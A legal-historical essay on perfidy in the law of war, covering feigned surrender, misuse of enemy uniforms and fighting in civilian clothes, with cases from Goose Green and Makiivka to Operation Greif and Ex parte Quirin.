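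A white flag is a less certain signal than raised hands. Its traditional legal meaning is a wish to talk, and the Hague Regulations protect the envoy who crosses the lines to do so. American, Canadian and Ivorian manuals warn that it does not necessarily mean surrender, while those of Belgium, Cameroon, France and the Dominican Republic treat it as a way to surrender. Britain's manual gives the traditional meaning but adds that in practice the flag has come to mean surrender when individual soldiers or a small party show it during an action. The ICRC also lists raising a white flag among the ways to surrender. Buchan concludes that the flag alone does not legally mean surrender, but the British manual seems closer to what soldiers do. A surrendering soldier should also drop his weapon and raise his hands, because his enemy may have been taught that the flag does not necessarily mean surrender.

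This disagreement makes little difference to the law of perfidy, which covers both false flags of truce and false surrenders. Feigned surrender is a central case because soldiers accepting a surrender have to leave cover and approach men who may still be armed. If soldiers stop taking that risk, their enemies have no reason to give up and will fight to the death. An army is not allowed to respond to a false surrender by refusing to take prisoners. As Crane (2026) argues in *Raising the Black Flag*, an order to kill surrendering soldiers is itself a crime.

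### Goose Green, 1982

In the Falklands War, British Lieutenant Jim Barry was killed at Goose Green when he went forward to accept what he thought was an Argentine surrender. According to an American military law textbook quoted by Buchan, some Argentine soldiers had raised a white flag, and enemy fire killed a lieutenant and the two soldiers with him. Apparently one group of Argentines was trying to surrender and another was not. The textbook calls the killing arguably treacherous if the men who raised the flag fired, but not if other Argentines fired without knowing about the flag.

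According to ParaData, the archive of Britain's airborne forces, Barry and the Argentines instead each thought the other side wanted to surrender, and friendly fire from nearby Darwin Hill added to the confusion. The source is a short biographical note, not an investigation, but a British regimental archive has little reason to excuse the men who killed a British officer. Confusion is therefore more likely than deliberate deceit, though deceit remains possible.

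The law allowed the British to keep fighting the Argentines who were still shooting, but not to attack those who had clearly surrendered. The British also did not have to walk into the open to collect the men who were surrendering. A former director of the British army's legal services later said that troops in the Falklands who were still under fire could stay in their positions and order surrendering soldiers to come forward. Buchan adds that men who refuse such an order have not submitted and remain lawful targets, unless obeying would put them in the crossfire.

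### Nasiriyah, 2003

American officials said that on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an Iraqi unit near Nasiriyah signalled that it was surrendering, then opened fire as US Marines approached, killing nine of them, BreakingNews.ie reported. Military sources put the wounded at about 40. A Pentagon spokeswoman accused Iraq of sending out soldiers with white flags to lure coalition troops into ambushes. Three days after the battle, the Heritage Foundation's *Perfidy in Iraq* (2003) treated the false surrender as an established fact.

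A later military investigation cast doubt on the casualty figure. According to the Associated Press, 18 Marines died in the fighting around the city that day, and investigators could confirm hostile fire as the cause of only eight of the deaths. American aircraft may have killed the other ten Marines because an air controller mistook their vehicles for the enemy's. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Details ‘Friendly Fire’ Casualties in Deadly Battle* adds that units had lost communication and commanders were confused about their own troops' locations. If the nine Marines in the first reports were among the 18, the investigation could not confirm that Iraqi fire had killed them all.

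That does not rule out a false surrender, but there is also an innocent explanation. A U.S. Marine Corps history of the battle describes part of the city as full of civilians, with deserters from an Iraqi army division and two kinds of militia among them. Marines could have seen deserters giving up and then come under fire from militiamen who had never offered to surrender. A finding of perfidy would require evidence that the men who signalled surrender also fired, or were working with those who did. Claims made by unnamed officials within days of a chaotic battle are too weak to establish that.

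Major General Stanley McChrystal of the Pentagon's Joint Staff said that American forces would continue to accept surrenders. They were legally required to, because Iraqis who had taken no part in a faked surrender kept their right to surrender. The Marines could still order surrendering Iraqis to disarm and come out into the open before anyone approached.

### Makiivka, 2022

The Makiivka killings are much better documented, because a Ukrainian soldier filmed the surrender on his phone and a drone filmed the aftermath. The New York Times traced the videos to a farmhouse in the village of Makiivka, in eastern Ukraine, and reconstructed the events in an investigation republished by The Irish Times (2022). In November 2022 Ukrainian soldiers ordered a group of Russians out of an outbuilding. Ten lay face down in the yard, apparently unarmed, and two of the Ukrainians relaxed and lowered their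 rifles. *Ukraine accuses Russia of #Makiivka perfidy through simulated surrender* (Coynash, 2022) adds that the Ukrainians then asked whether everyone was out.

An eleventh Russian came out and fired at one of the soldiers. A Ukrainian raised his rifle towards the gunman, and the recording stopped. The drone video shows the Russians apparently dead, most of them in the positions in which they had surrendered.

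Ukrainian prosecutors classified the incident as perfidy by the Russians. That is right if the gunman pretended to surrender, or if the group staged a surrender so that he could attack. But he may have refused to give up when the others did, and a soldier who has not surrendered may lawfully keep fighting. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, conceded that some of the Russians really meant to surrender (International Business Times, *Russian Soldiers Pretend To Surrender Before Opening Fire On Ukraine Army*), which makes a plot by the whole group less likely. Article 37 also requires a death, injury or capture, and the phone video ends without showing whether the gunman hit anyone.

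Whether the ten men on the ground were still protected is a separate legal question. The Moscow Times' *Visual Investigation Details Captive Russian Troops’ Deaths By Shooting* (2022) reports that Ukraine's human rights ombudsman, Dmytro Lubinets, argued that the Russians had feigned surrender and so could not count as prisoners of war. ZMINA, a Ukrainian human rights centre, similarly said that none of them was protected if the surrender was simulated. Both arguments go too far unless all ten took part in the pretence. Under Article 41, a man loses protection through his own hostile act or attempt to escape, so one man's shots do not make the others lawful targets.

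The Ukrainians could shoot back at the gunman immediately, even at some risk to the men on the ground, provided the expected harm to those men was not excessive. They may also have believed for a moment that the men on the ground were joining the attack. Iva Vukusic, a specialist in war crimes prosecutions at Utrecht University, told the New York Times that if nobody had searched the captives, the soldiers could not know whether they were armed. She considered the timing of the shooting critical. One or two bursts in the heat of the moment would not clearly be a crime, but killing the captives in revenge once the threat was over would be. The Third Geneva Convention forbids reprisals against prisoners, so even proven perfidy by the gunman would not excuse a revenge killing.

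The available evidence does not show when the shots were fired. Rohini Haar, a medical adviser at Physicians for Human Rights, thought most of the men had been shot in the head, which might suggest deliberate killing. Coynash quotes a former soldier who disputes this and points to bullet holes in the wall. But the New York Times found the fresh damage beside the place where the gunman had stood, so it does little to explain how the other ten died.

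The UN human rights office judged the footage highly likely to be authentic. Its report *Treatment of Prisoners of War and Persons Hors de Combat* (United Nations, 2023) described the videos as showing apparent summary executions and said the killings would be a war crime if deliberate. The National (2022) reported that Ukraine had opened a criminal investigation into the Makiivka incident. By March 2023 Ukraine was investigating five episodes of alleged mistreatment of Russian prisoners, but had brought none of those cases to court. Russia's defence ministry called the deaths "deliberate and methodical murder", and Russia opened its own investigation.

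### The hostages killed in Gaza

On 15 December 2023 Israeli soldiers in Shejaiya, a district of Gaza City, shot dead three hostages who had probably fled after their captors were killed. The men were shirtless, and one carried a stick with a makeshift white flag, Fabian (2023) reports in *IDF didn't consider hostages could be walking around warzone*. They were civilians, whom soldiers may not attack even if they do not surrender.

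The IDF's *The Findings of the Investigation into the Circumstances of the Deaths* (2023), published by the Israeli military, describes three earlier signs of hostages that soldiers took for tricks:

- On 10 December they found a note reading "Help" in Hebrew at the exit of a tunnel, beside the identity card of a Hamas member.
- On the same day, during a gun battle, they heard cries of "help" and "hostages" in Hebrew from inside a building. They suspected that militants wanted to lure them in, as had happened before, and that the building was full of explosives. They withdrew and directed tank and helicopter fire at it.
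- On 14 December a drone spotted signs reading "SOS" and "Help, 3 hostages" about 200 metres from where the men later died. Barrels of a type common at booby-trapped sites stood nearby, so the army suspected another trap.

The next day a soldier took the three men for a threat and shot two of them dead. The third fled, and commanders ordered their men to hold fire. About 15 minutes later the battalion commander heard the third man shouting for help in Hebrew and called to him to come out. When he did, two soldiers who had not heard the order over the noise of a tank killed him.

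Fear of a trick explains the missed chances to rescue the hostages better than it explains each of the shots. According to the inquiry, the first soldier had a limited view of the flag-bearer, and the third death resulted from the unheard order. But the inquiry also says that the soldiers had repeatedly encountered deception and were on high alert.

Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff, found no malice but said the deaths were preventable. The men had not moved threateningly and had held up a white flag, so the soldiers should have confirmed who they were before firing. The Times of Israel's *‘We failed in our mission,’ IDF chief acknowledges* (2023) reports that the army was not expected to dismiss the soldiers or put them on trial.

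His reasoning applies to enemy fighters too, since a Hamas member who clearly surrendered in the same way would also have been protected from attack. The soldiers had good reason not to enter a building that might explode, but that did not justify shooting three men walking in the open.

### Surrendering to a drone or a robot

A machine can approach a surrendering soldier without putting anyone at risk. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade announced that its drones and ground robots had captured Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region without an infantry assault. Explosive drones and robots had struck the Russian position, and the survivors gave up as another robot approached their wrecked dugout. According to Gwara Media, a Ukrainian news outlet, they wrote a note reading "We want to surrender", and drones then led them to Ukrainian lines. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports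 that a robot broadcast the message "Surrender or die" and 17 Russians came out with their hands up. Both accounts could be true if the note was a reply to the broadcast.

Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* says human operators ran the drones and robots, and that infantry entered only after the surrender. A person watching a video feed therefore almost certainly decided to stop attacking, and no software had to recognise the surrender signal.

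It is unclear how often soldiers surrender to robots or drones. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes three Russians surrendering to a remotely piloted ground vehicle near Lyman in January 2026 as probably the first such case, although a brigade had claimed one six months earlier. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has said that robots and drones took a position whose occupiers surrendered, but he did not name the operation. 404 Media, a technology news site, found an assault that seemed to fit, but the Wall Street Journal's report on it did not mention any Russians surrendering.

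During the Iraq war, the crew of an American Apache helicopter asked for advice about two insurgents who wanted to surrender. A military lawyer replied that they could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them. Buchan argues that any attacker who receives a valid offer of surrender must accept it, including a drone operator. An operator who can read a handwritten note through a camera can hardly claim that he missed the offer. The Russians could also show that they had submitted by following the drone. If they had been faking, they would have endangered only the drone until they reached the Ukrainian soldiers.

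Attackers who are out of danger do not always show restraint. A UN commission of inquiry reported to the UN Human Rights Council (2025) that both Russia and Ukraine had committed war crimes by using drones to kill or wound injured soldiers who could no longer fight. Russian deserters also told the commission that commanders had ordered them to kill enemy soldiers instead of taking them prisoner.

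## When may soldiers wear the enemy's uniform?

In a war between states, soldiers on land may not fight in the enemy's uniform. Governments disagree about whether soldiers may wear it to get close to the enemy if they take it off before the shooting starts. Additional Protocol I forbids that too, but Canada rejected this part of the rule when it ratified the treaty, and the United States never ratified the treaty at all. In the best-known trial on the question, in 1947, the court acquitted the German commando Otto Skorzeny and his co-defendants without giving reasons.

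### What the Hague Regulations left open

Article 23(f) of the Hague Regulations of 1907 forbids "improper use" of the enemy's flag, insignia and uniform, but does not define the term. *Trial of Otto Skorzeny and Others* (1949), a case report by the United Nations War Crimes Commission, which the Allies had set up to investigate war crimes, collects legal writers' views on which uses are improper.

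Hersch Lauterpacht, who edited a standard textbook on international law, wrote that theory and practice were unanimous in banning enemy uniform during actual attack and defence, because soldiers must be able to tell friend from foe. Writers disagreed about what soldiers could do before the first shot. Lawrence thought that troops could creep into an enemy position in enemy uniform, as long as they wore some distinctive badge once the fighting began. Hall would also have let them use the enemy's emblem to escape or to draw the enemy into action. Spaight, writing in 1911, saw little virtue in throwing off a disguise after it had served its purpose. He argued that if it was wrong to wear the enemy's uniform in a pitched battle, it was equally wrong to wear it up to the first shot. Lauterpacht observed that more and more writers had come to share this stricter view before the Second World War.

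Spaight's argument is hard to answer from a sentry's point of view, because he gains almost nothing if his attacker drops the disguise a second before firing. But the permissive view has some merit, because an army can protect itself against impostors with passwords and identity checks, as it does against spies. The suspicion that such tricks create also falls mainly on the army's own soldiers, not on civilians or medics.

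### Article 39(2) and the states that do not accept it

Article 39(2) of Additional Protocol I forbids soldiers to wear enemy uniforms during attacks, and also forbids them to do so to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. For states bound by the Protocol, the second half largely settles the argument over whether troops may infiltrate in enemy uniform. Troops who reach a bridge that way have used the uniform to favour an operation, even if they change before they fight. The first half covers preparing an attack as well as carrying it out, according to ICRC commentary cited by the Case Matrix Network, which publishes guidance on proving international crimes. A prisoner of war who escapes in a stolen uniform is probably outside the ban, provided he only wants to get home.

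Canada ratified the Protocol in 1990 with a reservation, reproduced in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Canada declined to be bound by the ban on using enemy uniforms to shield, favour, protect or impede military operations. It made no exception for attacks, so its soldiers still may not wear enemy uniforms during them. *Chapter 5* of a Canadian Armed Forces handbook for soldiers does not mention enemy uniforms in its list of forbidden tactics, but this is weak evidence of Canada's position because the chapter does not present the list as complete.

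The American position has changed little since the Second World War. The U.S. Army's 1940 manual said that armies had used enemy uniforms as a ruse, but that soldiers must discard them before opening fire. A handbook for ordinary soldiers specifically mentioned wearing them to approach the enemy without drawing fire. The Army's 2019 manual, which also applies to the Marine Corps, still prohibits wearing enemy uniforms in combat but permits it outside combat, for example to gather intelligence in enemy territory or evade detection. It does not mention approaching an enemy in order to attack him, so a commander planning to do that would have to rely on the general rule.

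The same manual applies the Protocol's wording about shielding and favouring operations to protective signs such as the red cross, but not to enemy uniforms. It also allows American forces to use enemy passwords and codes, because the enemy is expected to guard them. It warns soldiers that the enemy may treat them as spies if it captures them behind its lines in its uniform.

### Operation Greif

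In October 1944 Hitler ordered Skorzeny, who had helped to free Mussolini the year before, to form a unit to operate in American uniform during the coming Ardennes offensive. Its main task was to seize bridges over the Meuse in Belgium, with espionage and sabotage secondary. The European Center of Military History's *United States v. Otto Skorzeny et all* (2022) reproduces the US Army's 1948 review of the case, which describes the preparations in detail.

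The unit, the 150th Panzer Brigade, had three combat groups and a Commando Company of 150 to 200 men. Most of the commandos worked in teams of four, each with an American jeep, a leader, a driver, a rifleman and a "speaker", who spoke the best English. They practised American slang and drill, and some spent a few days in prisoner-of-war camps studying how Americans behaved. Their papers included driving licences, pay books and immunisation records.

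Most of the uniforms came from captured stocks. But at the Fürstenberg camp, two of Skorzeny's men insisted on special jackets that the warehouse did not have, and the commandant ordered his staff to take them from American prisoners. Some prisoners tore or burned their jackets.

The brigade was to follow the German armoured divisions, wearing German parachute jackets over American uniforms. Once through the American lines, the men were to take off the jackets and head for the bridges at Engis, Amay and Huy at night, avoiding contact with the enemy if they could. At the trial the defence said that the men had orders, if detected, to discard their American uniforms and fight openly as Germans.

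The army's review makes that hard to believe of the Commando Company, whose men had left their German uniforms in bags at a forester's house. A commando who had thrown away his parachute jacket as ordered would have had no German uniform to change into. The review adds that the brigade's troops had not been instructed to refrain from shooting.

The German armour did not break through as planned, and on 18 December Skorzeny gave up trying to capture the bridges. The brigade then fought as infantry and attacked the town of Malmedy.

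Some commando teams got behind American lines. Each man carried poison in case of capture. The Americans tried the men they caught as spies. A firing squad shot Günther Billing, Wilhelm Schmidt and Manfred Pernass, the crew of one jeep, at Henri-Chapelle in Belgium on 23 December, six days after their capture. Histories of the operation usually put the number executed at 16 to 18.

These executions do not show that the disguise was a war crime. The law of war lets a government send spies, but it lets the enemy punish spies it catches in the act. If a spy gets back to his own army first, the Hague Regulations protect him from later punishment for that spying.

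### What Skorzeny's acquittal decided

An American military court at Dachau tried Skorzeny and nine other officers of his brigade in August and September 1947. The main charge was that they had entered combat in American uniform and treacherously fired on and killed American soldiers. They were also charged with taking uniforms and Red Cross parcels meant for prisoners. During the trial the prosecution withdrew a further charge of involvement in mistreating and killing more than a hundred prisoners. The court acquitted two of the men partway through the trial, one at the prosecution's request, and the other eight at the end.

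The court gave no reasons, and its rules did not require any. The acquittals therefore established only that the prosecution had not proved these charges against these ten men, not that soldiers may lawfully approach an enemy in his own uniform. The United Nations War Crimes Commission warned that "no safe conclusion" could be drawn from them. It added that if the American manuals of the time were right about the law, they settled the whole case except for any actual fighting in American uniform.

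According to the commission, the evidence of such fighting consisted of two incidents. An American lieutenant, William O'Neill, testified that he had fought Germans in American uniforms around 20 December. According to the army's review, this was at Stavelot and he killed one of them. But his prisoners gave vague answers about their unit, such as "the 'First'" or "the 'Adolf Hitler'" division, and the commission thought their connection with Skorzeny's brigade too uncertain.

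The other incident involved one of the accused, Wilhelm Kocherscheidt. He admitted in an affidavit that, while on reconnaissance in American uniform, he had fired several shots at an American military police sergeant who approached him. The commission found no evidence that he had hit the sergeant. According to the army's review, however, Kocherscheidt described killing an American soldier near St Vith. If so, his acquittal is hard to explain, since even the most permissive writers condemned firing in enemy uniform. The commission's account is probably more reliable, because it describes the affidavit's contents and notes that he chose not to testify, whereas the review refers only to his "testimony".

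Kocherscheidt's lawyers also argued that he had been on a spying mission and was immune from punishment once he had returned to his own lines. Neither the commission nor the army's reviewer accepted this argument, because nobody had charged him with spying.

Taking uniforms from prisoners was a clearer breach of the law, because the 1929 Geneva Convention let prisoners keep their personal effects. The court acquitted on that charge as well, and the commission could only guess that the judges thought the offence too trivial to punish after they had rejected the main charge.

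The ICRC's *United States Military Court in Germany, Trial of Skorzeny and Others*, a teaching case, asks whether the court could have acquitted Skorzeny if Protocol I had applied. He would have lost the argument that his men could lawfully wear American uniforms as far as the bridges. But he might still have escaped conviction, because the Protocol does not make the use of enemy uniform a grave breach. The Rome Statute, as reprinted in the University of Nottingham's *Improper use of the military insignia and uniform of the enemy*, makes it a war crime only if it results in death or serious injury. On the commission's reading of the evidence, the prosecution had not linked any such casualty to the accused.

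### The raid on Karbala, 2007

On 20 January 2007, gunmen attacked a government compound in the Iraqi city of Karbala where American and Iraqi officials met to work on local security. The American Forces Press Service's *Karbala Attackers Used U.S. Army-Styled Uniforms to Gain Access* (2007) reports that the gunmen's American-style uniforms and weapons convinced Iraqi checkpoints to let them through. TIME's *An Ambush in Karbala*, which draws on the military's investigation, says that the attackers arrived in a convoy of eight sport-utility vehicles. They also carried American and Iraqi identity cards, according to the Sun Journal (2007). The disguise seems to have misled even the provincial governor, who at first said that the Americans had raided the building.

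The attack lasted five minutes. The gunmen killed one American soldier, wounded three and drove off with four others. They aroused suspicion at a later checkpoint, and Iraqi police began to follow them. When searchers reached the abandoned vehicles near the town of Mahawil, all four captives had been shot. Three were dead and the fourth died on the way to hospital, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

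It is less clear whom the disguise deceived. The Iraqi police said they had held their fire because the attackers wore American uniforms, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. RFE/RL's *Iraqi Police Said To Aid Insurgents In Karbala Attack* (2007) reports that a US Army investigation concluded the police had helped the attackers. Talking Points Memo's *Army*, a news post on the same findings, says the police had exploited "a level of trust" that American commanders placed in them to guard the compound. TIME adds that one attacker wore Iraqi army fatigues, and that investigators thought part of the assault force had been waiting inside.

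Searchers did recover American-type uniforms near the vehicles, so the police had not invented the disguise. Most likely, the disguise got the convoy past guards who knew nothing of the plan, while accomplices helped at the compound. Stricter checks at the outer checkpoints might have stopped the convoy, but the Americans also relied for protection on men who were working with the attackers.

### Camp Bastion, 2012

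On the night of 14 September 2012, 15 Taliban fighters in US Army uniforms broke into Camp Bastion, a large British base in Helmand province, Afghanistan, that American forces also used. They killed two US Marines, wounded 17 other people, destroyed six Harrier jets and severely damaged two more. The defenders killed 14 of the attackers and captured the last.

These men got onto the base because the perimeter fence was poorly watched, not because their uniforms fooled a guard. They cut through the fence in the dark, near an unmanned watchtower. The uniforms may have made defenders hesitate once the attackers were inside. The Marine Corps later forced two generals to retire over the base's poor defences.

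### Impostors and real allies who turn

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of attacks by outsiders in stolen or copied uniforms. The known cases vary widely in scale. Five Americans were killed at Karbala and two at Camp Bastion. On 21 April 2017, ten Taliban fighters in Afghan army uniforms drove two military pickup trucks into Camp Shaheen, an Afghan army headquarters near Mazar-i-Sharif. Afghan officials said that about 140 people had died and 160 were injured, while some press reports put the death toll as high as 256. The defence minister and the army's chief of staff resigned three days after the attack.

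Analysts have kept better counts of "insider attacks", in which real Afghan soldiers or police attacked the foreign troops working with them. By the usual counts, there were more than 40 such attacks in 2012, the worst year, and they caused about 60 coalition deaths, roughly one in seven of that year's total. NATO commanders blamed Taliban infiltration or influence for only about a quarter of the attacks and attributed most of the others to personal quarrels and grievances.

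The two sets of figures overlap. When an attacker in Afghan uniform dies or escapes, investigators may not know whether he was a soldier. Journalists covering insider attacks often noted that the attacker might have been an insurgent in disguise. The Karbala attack belongs partly in both groups, because outsiders in American dress had help from genuine Iraqi police.

Armies still need to distinguish outsiders in stolen uniforms from genuine soldiers who attack their partners, because the two call for different precautions. A password or a call to headquarters can expose an outsider, but checks at the gate will not stop a genuine soldier, who knows the password and has a valid identity card. The coalition therefore tightened its vetting of Afghan recruits and posted armed guards to protect its troops when they met their Afghan partners.

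### Why posing as a comrade is usually not perfidy

The International Cyber Law Toolkit specifies that a deception does not count as perfidy if the protection it exploits is based only on morality or on a body of law other than the law of war. A sentry who sees his own army's uniform holds his fire because of his orders, his loyalty and his country's criminal law, and would do so even if the Geneva Conventions did not exist. An attacker who exploits this restraint has deceived the sentry about which side the attacker is on.

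The 2019 American manual follows this distinction and lists fighting in the enemy's uniform separately from killing or wounding by perfidy. The distinction was less sharp under the broader Hague ban on treachery, so charging Skorzeny and his officers with treachery fitted the law of their time better than it would fit Article 37.

Wearing an enemy uniform can still be part of perfidy if another part of the disguise marks the wearer as protected. A soldier who puts on an enemy medic's uniform with a red cross armband and uses the disguise to kill has invited the enemy to spare him as a medic.

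The Red Cross parcels in Operation Greif are a harder example. In a teaching case, the ICRC asks whether using them to disguise an offensive would be perfidy. According to the army's review, the men were to use the contents, which included chocolate and soap, only for deception after they had broken through. On those facts, it probably would not be perfidy, because American rations would help a German pass as an American but would not lead anyone to believe that the law protected him.

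Article 39 covers only wars between states. *Misuse of established indicators*, published by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, says it is unsettled whether the customary ban extends to wars against armed groups, such as those in Iraq by 2007 and Afghanistan by 2012. The disguises at Karbala and Camp Bastion may therefore not have broken any settled international rule, although the governments concerned could still prosecute the attackers for murder under national law. Killing the four captives at Karbala was a war crime whatever the gunmen were wearing.

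## Is it unlawful to fight in civilian clothes?

Fighting in civilian clothes is sometimes unlawful. A fighter who does so may lose the right to prisoner-of-war status, face trial for murder, or commit perfidy, but none of these automatically entails the others. In wars between states, Additional Protocol I lets guerrillas go without a uniform or badge in some situations, provided they carry their weapons openly at the critical moments. The United States refused to ratify the treaty partly for that reason. In civil wars the rule has little effect, because captured rebels have no right to prisoner-of-war status whatever they wear.

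### Status, criminal liability and perfidy

An army may hold a **prisoner of war** until the fighting ends, but may not punish him merely for having fought. The Third Geneva Convention of 1949 gives this status to members of regular armed forces. It also covers resistance movements that belong to a party to the conflict, if they have a responsible commander, wear a fixed distinctive sign, carry arms openly and obey the laws of war.

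Lawful combatants also have immunity from the enemy's domestic law, so a soldier who shoots an enemy in battle is not guilty of murder. A fighter without this immunity may face a murder charge even if the person he killed was a legitimate target.

Fighting in civilian clothes is perfidy only if the fighter invites the enemy to trust him as a civilian. A gunman in civilian clothes who fires from an unwatched window has not done so, though he may still lose his right to be a prisoner of war and face a murder charge. Conversely, a uniformed soldier who commits perfidy by feigning a wound keeps that right, though the enemy may try him for the crime.

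Sleesman and Kingdon (2024), in *Unconventional Warfare Under Additional Protocol I*, argue that before 1977 a commander who sent men out without proper uniforms broke international law only if the men committed perfidy. The men risked trial if the enemy caught them, but their government had no duty to stop them. Article 44 of the Protocol made failing to distinguish oneself from civilians a violation in itself.

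### How Article 44(3) works

Under the first sentence of Article 44(3), combatants must normally distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during "a military operation preparatory to an attack". Sleesman and Kingdon, both US Army lawyers, read this as covering fighters who are preparing an attack and are armed and ready to fight, but not those who are fetching supplies or moving between camps. George Aldrich, who led the American delegation at the negotiations, accepted that a man could be a baker by day and a soldier by night. The Pentagon's manual rejects that idea. Richard (2019) shows in *Unofficial United States Guide to the First Additional Protocol* that the manual treats the duty as a general one, not limited to attacks and their preparation.

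The second sentence makes an exception where, "owing to the nature of the hostilities", an armed combatant cannot distinguish himself. He keeps his combatant status if he carries his arms openly during each engagement and while visible to the enemy during a "military deployment" before an attack in which he will take part. A fighter who meets these conditions does not commit perfidy merely by looking like a civilian.

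States disagreed about when deployment begins. Egypt counted only the last step, when fighters take up their firing positions. Britain counted any movement towards the place from which they would attack. Sleesman and Kingdon prefer a German formula that covers uninterrupted tactical movement towards that place. Egypt's reading would let guerrillas carry hidden weapons past several checkpoints and draw them at the last moment, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to carry arms openly while visible.

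The meaning of "visible" was also disputed. Egypt and the Palestine Liberation Organization took it to mean visible to the naked eye, while Australia took it to include visible by any form of surveillance. With drones and cameras in wide use, the Australian reading would make guerrillas visible almost all the time.

A fighter captured while failing to meet the minimum forfeits prisoner-of-war status, but his captors must still give him equivalent protections, including at any trial. A fighter captured later, while neither attacking nor preparing to attack, keeps his status under Article 44(5) despite what he did before.

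### An ambush in occupied territory

Suppose two states bound by the Protocol are at war and one has occupied part of the other. A resistance cell commanded by the occupied country's army plans to ambush a military convoy. The timetable below applies Sleesman and Kingdon's reading and assumes that the cell could not operate if its members wore badges.

| Time | What the guerrillas do | What Article 44 requires |
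|---|---|---|
| 2 p.m. | They study the route and collect food in a farmhouse. | Nothing yet, because they are not armed and ready to fight. |
| 6 p.m. | They walk separately to a barn near the road with rifles hidden in sacks. | The normal duty has begun, but the exception lets them wait. On Britain's reading this may already be deployment. |
| 10 p.m. | They leave the barn together for the ambush site. | They must carry their rifles openly whenever the enemy can see them. |
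| 11 p.m. | They open fire on the convoy. | They must carry their rifles openly throughout the fight. |
| 8 a.m. | They are at home, with the rifles buried. | Nothing. If the enemy captures them now, they are prisoners of war. |

Suppose a fighter in civilian clothes hides her rifle under her coat and approaches an occupying army's sentry. If he finds it, she loses prisoner-of-war status and the occupier can try her under its criminal law. If he lets her come close because he takes her for a farmer, and she shoots him, she also commits perfidy.

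If soldiers arrest her only the next morning, she again qualifies as a prisoner of war. In Sleesman and Kingdon's view, the occupier could still try her for perfidy, but not for otherwise lawful acts of war in the ambush. She therefore benefits from getting away, much as the older law protects a spy who has returned to his own army.

It is less certain that the guerrillas who followed the timetable would escape all punishment. Aldrich thought the enemy could still prosecute them for failing to distinguish themselves from civilians, though not for fighting. Sleesman and Kingdon disagree, and the treaty's text supports their view, since it would be odd to punish people for not doing something the treaty accepts they cannot do.

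### Decolonisation and the American objection

The exception came out of the wars against colonial rule. Newly independent states thought the existing rules did not suit those wars, and they resented colonial powers' refusal to treat captured "freedom fighters" as prisoners of war. Many of the Protocol's drafters also believed that the 1949 conditions effectively outlawed partisan warfare, because a guerrilla who wore a badge in occupied territory would soon be captured or killed.

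At the 1974–1977 conference, many post-colonial and communist states wanted to free fighters in wars of national liberation from the duty to wear uniforms. Egypt said regular soldiers should still have to wear them. These states got Article 1(4) to classify struggles against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international conflicts. But they failed to reserve the relaxed dress rule in Article 44 for one side, and it applies to partisans in any international conflict.

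President Ronald Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that the Protocol was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed", and said one reason was that irregular fighters hiding among civilians would endanger them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that soldiers would treat civilians more harshly if they believed their opponents were free to pose as civilians and still claim prisoner-of-war status. The Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that guerrillas would often have a better legal position than regular troops.

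Defenders of the exception reply that guerrillas need a reason to obey the law. A partisan gains nothing by showing his rifle before attacking if the enemy will hang him on capture either way. The exception offers him prisoner-of-war status in return for meeting a minimum standard that is realistic for him. Sofaer was right that the exception lets fighters stay hidden longer, but it does not permit attacks on civilians, and a prisoner of war can still stand trial for war crimes.

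It is hard to tell who was right, because fighters dressed as civilians long before 1977 and most guerrilla wars since then have been civil wars, to which Article 44 does not apply. American interests have also changed. Washington feared that the Soviet Union would use the article to legitimise communist insurgencies, but Sleesman and Kingdon think the United States and its partners are now more likely to be the ones supporting partisans.

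Many American allies joined the Protocol but narrowed the exception by declaration. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Britain limited it to occupied territory and wars of national liberation. Italy and Spain limited it to occupied territory only. A British partisan inside the enemy's own country therefore could not rely on it.

Sleesman and Kingdon prefer the test Macak and Schmitt propose in *Enemy Controlled Battlespace*. The test is whether the enemy controls the area so firmly that partisans who distinguished themselves from civilians would have no meaningful chance of success. This test is closer to the text, which does not mention occupation, but it leaves more room for dispute.

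### Saboteurs and rebels in court

In *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), the US Supreme Court considered the case of eight German saboteurs who had landed on the American coast in uniform, then changed into civilian clothes. The court held that an enemy who discards his uniform to destroy life or property behind the lines is an unlawful belligerent "subject to trial and punishment". A military commission had tried the men, and the United States executed six of them. The saboteurs had not yet blown anything up or hurt anyone, so their conduct could not have met the modern definition of prohibited perfidy.

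*Mohamed Ali v Public Prosecutor* arose from Indonesia's conflict with Malaysia, which then included Singapore. On 10 March 1965, two men left a bag holding 25 pounds of nitroglycerine on the stairs of a Singapore office building. The explosion killed two bank secretaries and a third person. A boatman later found the bombers clinging to a plank at sea. At their trial for murder, they said they were Indonesian soldiers and had been in uniform when the boatman rescued them, but he testified that they had not been in uniform.

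According to the law report reprinted by the ICRC, the defence argued that a soldier who commits sabotage in civilian clothes may have committed a war crime, but not an ordinary crime. The prosecution argued that wearing civilian clothes was not a war crime but exposed the men to ordinary criminal law. The Privy Council in London, then Malaysia's final court of appeal, upheld the murder convictions on 29 July 1968, the date given in the International Crimes Database's *Bin Haji Mohamed Ali and Another v. Public Prosecutor*. The court held that even regular soldiers forfeit prisoner-of-war status if they commit sabotage in civilian clothes and are still wearing them when captured. An English court restated the ruling in December 2017, according to vLex's *Osman Bin Haji Mohammed Ali v Public Prosecutor*.

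The Protocol might have changed the court's reasoning more than the result. Article 44(5) might have preserved the men's prisoner-of-war status, because they were no longer attacking anything when the boatman found them. But that status would not have excused the bombing of an office building full of civilians, which the court did not need to consider as a separate ground.

ICRC's *Nigeria, Pius Nwaoga v. The State* reprints the Nigerian Supreme Court's judgment of 3 March 1972 in a case from the country's civil war. In July 1969 Nwaoga, a lieutenant in the rebel Biafran army, went into federal territory in plain clothes to point out another rebel soldier, Robert Ngwu, to the officers sent to kill him. Ngwu had allegedly put £800 of rebel money into his own business and agreed to repair an airfield for the federal government. The court upheld Nwaoga's murder conviction, holding that a rebel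 officer disguised as a civilian was liable like any civilian, whether or not he was acting under orders.

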